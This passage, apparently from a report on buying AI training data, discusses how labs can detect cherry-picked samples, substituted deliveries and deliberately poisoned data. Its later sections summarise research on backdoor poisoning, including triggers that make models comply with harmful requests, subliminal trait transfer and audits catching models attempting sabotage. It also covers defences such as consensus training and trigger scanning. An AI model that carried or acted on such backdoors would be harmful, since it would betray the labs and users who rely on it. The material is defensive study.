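*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and then saw several balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender could show a receiver a limited number of the drawn balls, and the receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

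The table shows the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate when senders could show at most three balls. A correlation of 1 would mean receivers always knew the colour.

| Balls the sender could choose from | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

A sender with ten balls from the yellow urn has only one A on average, so it usually has to show a worse ball, which reveals the urn's colour. With 50 balls, it has about five As and can easily show three. A moderate amount of choice can therefore help the receiver, but a lot of choice makes the evidence nearly worthless, and a vendor picking 50 items from 10,000 has a lot of choice.

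Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from, but their estimates were still too high, by about five percentage points on average with three or ten balls and by 12 points with 50. Senders with ten or 50 balls showed almost as many as the rules allowed, so forcing them to show three would have changed little. Likewise, a marketplace that requires every seller to provide a sample of a certain size can stop sellers from withholding samples, but not from cherry-picking them.

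A minority of senders avoided showing their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to mislead the receiver. Some vendors may have similar scruples, but good intentions don't always lead to a representative sample. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, studied a sender that wants the receiver to be well informed but also wants to push the receiver's decision slightly in one direction. If the sender has many true anecdotes, it picks one close to the extreme, even though it almost certainly has another that would reveal the truth. If it can commit to a selection rule in advance, it does best to choose a representative anecdote. So a vendor and a lab could both gain by agreeing on how to draw the sample before anyone looks at the items.

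### Data the seller leaves out

A vendor can also leave unfavourable items out of everything it shows. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, points out that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. Suppose 60% of the tasks from a good source are difficult, compared with 40% from a poor one. A vendor with 15,000 tasks from the poor source can discard 5,000 easy ones, leaving 6,000 difficult and 4,000 easy, the same mixture as 10,000 tasks from the good source. In Gao's model, the receiver can't detect the omission from the data alone. The receiver needs some idea of how much data the sender started with, and the deception fails if the receiver knows the exact amount.

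Omission matters less for many training datasets than for the evidence in this model, because the lab is buying the items themselves. If the vendor removes 5,000 of its 15,000 tasks and sells only the other 10,000, the lab gets the mixture it was promised. The lab has a problem if the vendor delivers all 15,000 instead, or if the data are meant to be a complete record, as with the dataset of research awards that left out certain companies.

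### When the delivered data differ from the sample

An honest random sample doesn't protect the lab if the vendor delivers different data. The vendor might draw 50 items at random from an excellent dataset, win the sale and then deliver those 50 items along with 9,950 generated by a script. The lab would find every sampled item in the delivery, so checking for them wouldn't expose the substitution.

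Substitution can happen without planned fraud. A vendor may update the dataset between the sample and the sale, or fill a gap with material from a subcontractor. As with fraud, the lab's sample no longer describes what it has bought.

A cryptographic commitment can prevent the seller from switching datasets, as it does in secure appraisal. Combined with a sample that the buyer draws, it also prevents cherry-picking. The commitment relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string.

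A Merkle tree lets the lab check part of a dataset without having all of it, which a single fingerprint of the whole dataset would not allow. In the version that *PrivaDE* (2025) describes, the vendor takes a fingerprint of each item together with its number. It then joins these fingerprints in pairs, takes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left, called the root.

The sale could then proceed as follows:

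1. **The vendor fixes the dataset.** It numbers the items, calculates the root, and sends the lab a signed copy of the root and the number of items.
2. **The lab draws the item numbers at random.** The two sides agree on the size of the sample beforehand, so that the lab can't keep asking for more.
3. **The vendor reveals those items with proofs.** The proof for each item consists of the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. For 10,000 items, this takes 14 fingerprints.
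4. **The lab checks the proofs and inspects the items.** If a recalculated root doesn't match the original, the vendor has changed the item or its number.
5. **The vendor delivers the whole dataset, and the lab recalculates the root from it.** If the roots match, the lab has received exactly the dataset from which it drew the sample.

The vendor must fix the dataset before it learns the item numbers. Otherwise, it could put good items in those positions and anything in the others. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) uses the same order to check work done on someone else's computers. The contractor commits to its answers before learning which ones the customer will check.

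The lab also has to draw the numbers in a way the vendor can't predict. If the two sides calculated them from the root with a fixed formula, the vendor could keep reordering its items until the formula picked good ones. If 20% of the items were good, getting a sample of five good ones would take only about 3,000 attempts.

A vendor may worry that the lab will choose item numbers strategically, for example if similar items are stored together. *DEFS*, a protocol for selling data with free samples, prevents either side from choosing which items the buyer sees. To do this, each side could seal a random number, and they could then open both and use the sum to draw the sample.

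The method can fail without two precautions. First, the lab should count any item the vendor refuses to reveal as defective, unless the two sides agreed on exceptions beforehand. Otherwise the vendor could simply withhold the bad items. Second, the vendor should add a long random string to each item before fingerprinting it. Otherwise the lab could discover a short item, such as a rating from 1 to 5, by fingerprinting every possible answer and finding the match.

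If the roots don't match after delivery, the lab knows that something has changed but not what. The vendor can make disputes easier by also handing over every item's fingerprint at the start, which takes less than a megabyte for 10,000 items. In *BlockMarkchain* (2020), a buyer can dispute a single piece of the data by submitting it with its proof to a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. The vendor's signature on the root also protects the vendor, because the buyer can't invent a bad item and claim that the vendor sent it.

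A program that settles disputes by checking a few random pieces offers weaker protection. *PriME-Deal* (2026) guarantees that such a check catches a cheating seller with probability at least 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, the chance of finding one bad piece among *m* in *ℓ* random checks. With 10,000 pieces and 300 checks, that minimum is only 3%. A lab that already has the full delivery can check every fingerprint itself.

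### What a commitment doesn't establish

The method guarantees that the sample is random and that the delivery matches it, but it doesn't stop a vendor from committing to bad data. The lab can still overlook a defect, such as disguised machine-written answers.

The root doesn't show who made the data either. A vendor could calculate a root for answers it copied from a competitor or generated with a model. *BlockMarkchain* has a third party certify the data and sign the root, which links the certificate to one exact dataset. But a certifier that receives only the finished files may know no more about their origin than the lab does.

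Refund protocols may cover only technical faults. In *DEFS*, buyers can get a refund if a decryption key is faulty or the decrypted data have the wrong format. A buyer whose data are correctly formatted but contain wrong answers can't get one this way.

The vendor also can't commit to data that don't exist yet, so for made-to-order data, it can only commit to each batch once that batch is finished.

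### Testing the sample after delivery

Most vendors probably won't use Merkle trees, but a lab can still check afterwards whether a sample was plausibly a random draw. Suppose a vendor says it drew 50 items at random, and the lab finds no defects in them. After delivery, the lab draws 200 other items at random and finds 30 defective. If all 250 items were random draws from the same dataset, the probability that none of the 30 defective items would be in the vendor's sample is about 1 in 1,300, so the vendor's claim is hard to believe.

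This calculation is Fisher's exact test, a standard statistical method. For a fair comparison, the same reviewers should check both groups of items without knowing which is which, because they may judge more strictly once they suspect the vendor.

The test is weak when defects are rare. If 3% of the delivered items are defective, a random sample of 50 has a 22% chance of containing none, so one clean sample isn't suspicious. The lab can learn more by combining purchases. If the same vendor provides four clean samples of 50 and each delivery is 3% defective, the chance of this happening with random draws is about 1 in 440. Farina and colleagues note that proving selection requires either direct evidence, such as an audit of how the sender chose, or a pattern over repeated observations.

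A lab can also compare the sample with the full delivery on features unrelated to quality. In the Beijing order described earlier, outsourcing firms polished the first 5% of each delivery. If a vendor took even five sample items from that part, the lab could look up their positions in the delivered file. Five random items would all fall in the first 5% only about three times in ten million. A careful cheat would shuffle the file, but dates, contributors' names or answer lengths might still reveal how the sample was chosen. The lab should decide which features to compare before looking, because if it compares 20 of them, one will probably look suspicious by chance.

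A failed test can't always show what went wrong. The vendor may have cherry-picked the sample, replaced the rest of the dataset, or corrected mistakes in the sample before sending it. If sampled items are missing from the delivery or appear in a worse version, substitution or correction is more likely than cherry-picking. The lab can more easily hold the vendor responsible if the contract says how the vendor must draw the sample. The lab also needs to run the test while it can still withhold payment.

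### Pilots, staged payment and full scans

In a paid pilot, the lab buys a small part of the data before deciding on the rest. If a lab wants 10,000 items at 50 yuan each, a pilot of 500 items costs 25,000 yuan, compared with 500,000 for the full order. An honest vendor might refuse to give away 500 items, but it has much less reason to refuse to sell them. The lab can train on these items, and if they count towards the full order, a successful pilot adds little beyond the inspection and the delay.

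But paying for items doesn't make them representative. A vendor can cherry-pick a pilot from a finished dataset, so the lab should still draw the items itself. A made-to-order pilot has the same weakness as an unpaid trial batch, because other people may produce the rest of the data.

Staged payment deals better with that second problem. *A fair protocol for data trading based on Bitcoin transactions* (Delgado-Segura, Pérez-Solà and colleagues, 2017) explains that a buyer who pays first may receive nothing, and a seller who delivers first may never be paid. If the vendor in the example delivers ten batches of 1,000 items and the lab pays for each after checking it, neither side risks more than one batch, worth 50,000 yuan, at a time. The lab should choose which items to check only after each batch arrives, so that the vendor can't polish those items and script the others.

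The last batch needs the most careful check, because the vendor has no later payments to lose. If honest work again costs 40 yuan an item, the vendor earns 10,000 yuan on an honest last batch and about 50,000 on a scripted one that passes, so cheating pays unless the lab catches it at least 80% of the time. If the lab has held back a tenth of each earlier payment, a vendor caught cheating also loses 45,000 yuan, so catching it 42% of the time is enough to deter it. As with a warranty, they may need an independent reviewer in case the lab is dishonest.

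A full scan checks every delivered item. It is best for defects that software can recognize but a small sample would probably miss, such as reworded test questions and duplicates. Expert review is too expensive to use on every item. At ten minutes each, checking 10,000 answers would take almost 1,700 hours, so the lab would have experts check a random sample and use software for the rest. The lab should run both checks before training, since deleting a bad item is much easier than removing what a model has learned from it.

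These arrangements can make a free sample unnecessary. If the lab can inspect the first batch before paying and cancel the rest of the order, a free sample mostly saves it the time of arranging a contract. The same is true if the lab can scan all of a finished dataset and reject it without paying. But unless the scan takes place in a sandbox, the vendor has to trust the lab not to keep a copy.

Reputation can also replace some of these precautions. In *Privacy and data balkanization*, Huberman and Hogg (2021) argue that organizations that care enough about their reputations can do without the more complex cryptography, and that the protection they need depends partly on whether they can go to court afterwards. A lab that has bought good data from the same vendor for years may need only occasional random checks, but it has more reason to ask for a commitment from a new reseller that could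 disappear after one sale.

Free samples remain useful when a lab is choosing between many unfamiliar vendors. The lab can't run 30 paid pilots, but it can look at 20 items from each vendor and rule out those with the wrong format, the wrong subject or obvious mistakes. Even a cherry-picked sample works, because a vendor whose best 20 items are poor is unlikely to have a good dataset. Samples are less useful for deciding what to buy. Huberman and Hogg note that a few items can't show whether a dataset suits a buyer with specialized needs, who may then offer much less than the data are worth or not buy at all. For such a buyer, a paid pilot on the buyer's own task is usually worth the cost.

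## Deliberately poisoned data

Random samples, pilots and full scans protect a lab only against defects that somebody can recognize. Noisy or unrepresentative data tend to make a model worse, which gives the lab a reason to look for the cause, but poisoned data may produce no such sign. The trigger for a backdoor might be a phrase, a topic or a writing style, and it might make the model answer a request it should refuse. Anyone who tests the model without the trigger is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

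### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to measure an attacker's power by the share of the training data they controlled. By that measure, larger models looked safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to alter more of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

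Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger. On their scale, an increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Vendors mostly sell data for post-training, so a second set of experiments is more relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with eight billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 items to 100,000. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as models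 trained without the poison.

In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives labs' usual post-training, or whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents. Their largest model was also far smaller than those of the leading labs, so 250 documents is not a reliable estimate of what an attack on such a lab would need.

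If the number does stay roughly constant, the poisoned share of a dataset shrinks as the dataset grows. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, the lab must inspect about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. In a dataset of 10,000 documents, that is only 120. A sample of 1,000 from ten million has just the 2.5% chance given earlier. Random samples are therefore more useful for the small datasets that vendors sell for post-training than for huge collections of text, as long as the lab can recognize a poisoned document.

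### Whether anyone would recognize the poison

Crude poison is fairly easy to recognize. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) reports a test in which an AI judge checked answers that outside computers had contributed to a shared training run. The judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned text answers when it judged immediately, but only 3.75% when it reasoned step by step. A lab that screens samples with AI should let it reason before it judges them.

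Searching for strange phrases is less reliable, because a trigger can be ordinary language. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) used African American Vernacular English as the trigger. Small models trained on the poisoned data became more toxic when users wrote in that dialect, while their answers to standard American English changed comparatively little. The data contained no odd phrase for a filter to find, but anyone who read the poisoned answers would have seen that they were toxic.

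In the hardest cases, no single item looks wrong. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on the numbers, sometimes developed a preference for cats too. Ordinary prose can have the same effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on faithful paraphrases by a model with a preference for dolphins raised the second model's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when the text contradicted the preference.

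*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) points to a theorem that helps explain this. If two models start from the same parameters, training one on anything the other has written moves it closer to the other, provided the training step is small enough. Most of the evidence comes from such pairs, and results for models with different origins are mixed. The risk is therefore greatest when a vendor writes its data with the same open model that the lab is training.

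Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it in its title to LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a model could also acquire a trait when they trained all its parameters, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared with more training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer varies between models and that some traits do not transfer easily. It also presents a modified training method that reduces the transfer while keeping much of what the data were meant to teach.

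Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, but *Mechanist* (2026) found that a model trained only on answers that had passed a safety filter could still give unsafe ones.

Close reading may not reveal whether a dataset is harmful either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI models 100 items from a dataset and asked whether training on it would make a particular model misbehave in a particular way, such as by flattering users. They knew the answers because they had trained models on all 32 of their datasets. The best of the 17 forecasting models ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

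A purpose-built forecaster reached 80%. Its AI auditor could search all 1,000 items in each dataset but read only 100 to 200 of them. The forecaster combined the auditor's report with records of how often each kind of misbehaviour had followed training on other datasets. A lab that keeps records of its purchases could build something similar. However, these datasets had narrow flaws and no hidden triggers. A backdoor would probably be harder to forecast, because the forecaster would have to guess the trigger as well as the behaviour.

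### Why testing a sample on its own can mislead

A lab that finds no poison by reading the sample might train a small model on it and look for odd behaviour. This will almost certainly fail if the sample is small. A random 1.2% of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents contains three of them on average. A careful reader needs only one to detect the poisoning, but three are far too few to plant a backdoor that the lab could measure, given that 100 weren't enough in Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

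Even a sample made up entirely of poisoned data can look harmless by itself. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. The second model now answered in German 72% of the time when the user mentioned the name Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone didn't have this effect, so adding the clean lists caused the change.

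Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Someone who falls ill whenever they eat a curry containing peanuts may blame the curry, but after eating several curries without peanuts and staying well, they will blame the peanuts. Similarly, the poisoned lists alone fit two patterns, because German could go with lists of numbers or with Michael, and a model trained only on them tends to link German to the lists. The clean lists rule out that link and leave the one between German and Michael.

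The pattern also appeared in a small image classifier and in models trained on examples of cheating at graded tasks. But the language models had only four and eight billion parameters, and the researchers constructed the data themselves. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and unrelated clean data usually had little or no effect. In earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review, clean data left the poison as strong as before, weakened it, or confined its effect to the trigger. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that clean data will either dilute poison or strengthen it.

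It is better for a lab to test a sample in an ablation that adds it to the lab's own data than to test it alone. The result still depends on which items the sample contains. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that one selection of 5% of a harmful dataset led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%. Those were deliberate selections, and random samples would presumably differ less. Even with a good sample, the lab will see a backdoor only if its test questions happen to include the trigger.

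### What generosity signals when the data are poisoned

Suppose again that a vendor the lab trusts earns 3 from a first order and 7 from later ones. The lab has only a 10% chance of noticing poisoned data before it reorders, and an attacker values the use of its data at 20 on top of the sales. The table shows the most each seller would spend on a giveaway that won the lab's trust.

| Seller | Most it would spend |
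|---|---:|
| A vendor with good data | 10 |
| A vendor that doesn't know its data are poisoned | 10 |
| A vendor that knows but wants only the sale | 9.3 |
| An attacker that wants the lab to use the data | 29.3 |

A vendor that doesn't know its data is poisoned might have one saboteur, like the one Cox interviewed, among hundreds of contractors. As with any vendor unaware of a defect, its willingness to give free samples shows only that it is confident in its data, and a refusal wouldn't be a sign of poison either. But this vendor has no reason to interfere with a random draw, and it has good reason to help the lab check, since it would want to know about any poison.

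A vendor that knows exactly which items are poisoned can delete them at little cost. A vendor is more troublesome if it knows only that someone has tampered with the data and would rather sell it than pay for new data. If the data were full of ordinary mistakes, the buyer would probably discover the problem through an ablation and stop ordering. But a dataset with a few hundred poisoned items among 100,000 good ones may be as useful as a clean one, so this vendor will usually keep its customer.

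A giveaway would separate this vendor from an honest one only if it cost between 9.3 and 10, which would leave the honest vendor with at most 0.7 of its potential gain of 10. If the lab never notices the poison, both vendors gain 10, and no giveaway can separate them.

A sample is unlikely to expose this vendor, which can pick items by contributors it trusts. Even if the lab insists on drawing 50 items at random from a dataset of 100,000 that includes 250 poisoned items, it has only a 12% chance of drawing a poisoned one, and the reviewer might not recognize it. The vendor would probably agree to the draw, so the lab couldn't identify such a vendor by waiting for a refusal.

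The signalling argument reverses for deliberate poisoning, because an attacker can afford to give away data more easily than an honest vendor can. If labs demanded larger and larger free samples as proof of good faith, honest vendors would drop out first. Labs also can't identify an attacker by waiting for a vendor to refuse a sample, because an attacker will willingly provide a clean one.

An offer of free samples is not enough reason for a lab to suspect a vendor. Suppose one vendor in 1,000 is an attacker, and that all attackers offer samples while 40% of honest vendors do. About one in 400 of the vendors that offer samples is then an attacker, which is a higher share than among all vendors but still very low.

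An attacker can also put poisoned data in a free sample. An attacker that only wants the lab to use its data doesn't need a sale if the lab adds the sample to its training set. A lab that keeps to an evaluation-only licence therefore protects itself as well as the vendor. A lab that wants to train on free data should check it as carefully as data it has bought.

### Finding the seller and holding it liable

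A lab could buy only from companies it can identify and sue. This should work reasonably well on vendors that care about money, because liability gives a vendor that is unaware of tampering a reason to vet its contractors, and one that suspects tampering a reason to investigate instead of staying quiet.

A penalty works much less well on attackers than on vendors trying to save money. As with a warranty, the penalty has to be larger when the lab is less likely to trace the harm. If the lab can trace 5% of cases, a penalty of 20 is enough to deter a vendor that saves 1 by selling tampered data instead of replacing it. For an attacker that values the use of its data at 20, the penalty would have to be at least 400, and the attacker may have sold the data through a company with no assets, which could not pay.

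Methods for tracing harm to its source are also immature. Researchers are developing ways to estimate how much each training item contributed to a model's behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* is encouraging, because the large difference between its two selections suggests that such methods can tell which items are more influential. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether training on insecure code pushes a model's parameters in a similar direction to the harmful answers the model later gives. But in both cases, the researchers began with data they knew to be harmful. A lab would first have to discover the backdoor and then search data from many vendors, any of which could argue that the fault lay elsewhere.

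### Records of who made the data

Provenance records list who or what produced each item, when, and with which tools. They are most useful once the lab has found something wrong. Suppose a contractor who wrote 500 of a dataset's 100,000 items poisoned 250 of them. If the lab identifies a single poisoned item, it can discard all 500 of the contractor's items, removing all the poison while losing only 0.5% of the data.

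The lab could also use records of which model wrote the data to tell whether subliminal learning is a serious risk. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data as safeguards that may still work when content filters don't, but it has no experiment to support this.

A little evidence suggests that such tests can work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a person and an automated auditing agent work together to examine several models. They identified three that were overtly trying to commit sabotage and didn't flag two benign ones. The test was small, and a model that hides its intentions would be harder to catch.

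Provenance records should help most when the vendor is honest and doesn't know about the poison, because they may help the lab find the dishonest contractor. A dishonest vendor can invent them, so they should hardly help at all when the attacker runs the company. They also can't show what a contractor intended.

### Buying from several suppliers

A lab could also buy the same kind of data from several vendors and keep only what the datasets have in common, since an attacker can poison its own data but not its competitors'. Mixing the datasets isn't enough, because the model would still learn from the poisoned items. The other vendors' clean items might even strengthen a backdoor by providing a contrast to the poisoned ones.

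Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a better way to combine them:

1. The lab trains a separate copy of its model on each supplier's data.
2. The copies jointly write new answers to the questions in the datasets, one word or part of a word at a time.
3. For each possible next word, the lab takes the lowest probability that any copy gives it, then scales these figures up so that they add to 100%.
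4. The lab trains a fresh copy of its model on the new answers.

Suppose three copies of the model give a brand name probabilities of 60%, 2% and 1% as the next word. The average is 21%, so one supplier could make the model advertise the brand fairly often, whereas the minimum is 1%. Another version of the method changes the original model's probabilities only when all the copies move them in the same direction.

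In one test, Narang and colleagues trained four copies of a model to recognize what users were asking for, and trained some of them on bad medical advice as well. The final model recognized more than 86% of requests, up from 66% before training, and gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of its answers. This was true even when three of the four copies had learned from the bad advice. Training on all the data pooled together preserved more of the harmful behavior. The method also suppressed most of a preference for an animal that had been passed on through lists of numbers, where no reader could have detected it.

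If every copy must agree, the lab loses anything useful that one supplier failed to teach. Narang and colleagues tried requiring only three of the four copies to agree. This recovered a useful behaviour that one dataset lacked, but it let through harm that three suppliers shared. The number of bad medical answers, out of 80, rose from one with one bad supplier to 36 with three.

These are the strongest experimental results for any reply that doesn't require the lab to know what it is looking for. But Narang and colleagues built the datasets themselves, and their main tests didn't include a backdoor with a hidden trigger. They also didn't test the method against suppliers that knew about it and adapted. The method requires the lab to know which supplier provided each item, and one attacker posing as several suppliers could create false agreement.

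The same thing could happen by accident. When vendors pass orders down through layers of subcontractors, two apparently independent vendors may be selling the work of the same people. The method also requires the lab to buy similar data several times, which may be impossible for records that only one company holds.

### Testing the trained model

The last defence is to look for the backdoor in the model itself. Ordinary tests of ability aren't enough to find it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. The models' average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of clean models' scores, although scores on a truthfulness test sometimes moved by as much as 10 points.

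Hughes and colleagues then tried to recover the triggers. They assumed that the tester has the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor the trigger. The simplest method, which was also the most successful, added each of about 24,000 candidate words to some 150 test questions and ranked the words by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. More elaborate search methods never found the trigger, and instead found phrases that weakened the model's safeguards in general.

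The simple method had a large advantage because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. Trying every word takes 3.6 million questions, and trying every pair of words from the same list would take about 86 billion. A lab that has bought the data is better placed than these testers because it can take its candidates from the data, though this helps much less if the trigger is a topic or a style than if it is a phrase.

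Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that doesn't need a list of triggers. It extracts text that the model has memorized, looks for suspicious phrases in it and checks whether they have the effects typical of a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner was less consistent at detecting backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models, but this is mainly a problem for outsiders, since a lab has full access to a model it trained.

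*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close in meaning to a planted trigger, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could still search the purchased data for text similar to such phrases.

None of these searches suits a trait that has no trigger and that nobody has thought to test for. Egan and colleagues' method for this case requires several datasets from the same generating model. The lab trains a separate copy of its model on each dataset and records how the parameters change. A trait of the generating model should change every copy in much the same way, while the skills taught should vary between datasets. For each direction of change, the method in effect divides the average across the copies by the variance.

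Suppose training on four datasets changes a skill by 8, 2, 6 and 0, and a trait by 1, 1.1, 0.9 and 1. The skill has the larger average change, 4 compared with 1, but its variance is 10, while the trait's is 0.005. Dividing the average by the variance gives 0.4 for the skill and 200 for the trait, so the trait stands out. The lab can then exaggerate the trait's change in a model and see which topics start to appear in the model's output.

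Egan and colleagues used this method to recover animal preferences in a seven-billion-parameter model, then suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. The method should suit a vendor that writes all its data with one model. It is unlikely to detect a saboteur's changes to a few hundred items in a single dataset, because they would appear in only one of the copies.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes from earlier experiments that a lab that finds a backdoor can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove it, though more specialized training has reduced some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. The lab can also monitor the model while people use it. In controlled experiments, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity ranked cases in which it was about to misbehave above normal ones more than 99% of the time, even when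 they were built without any information about the trigger.
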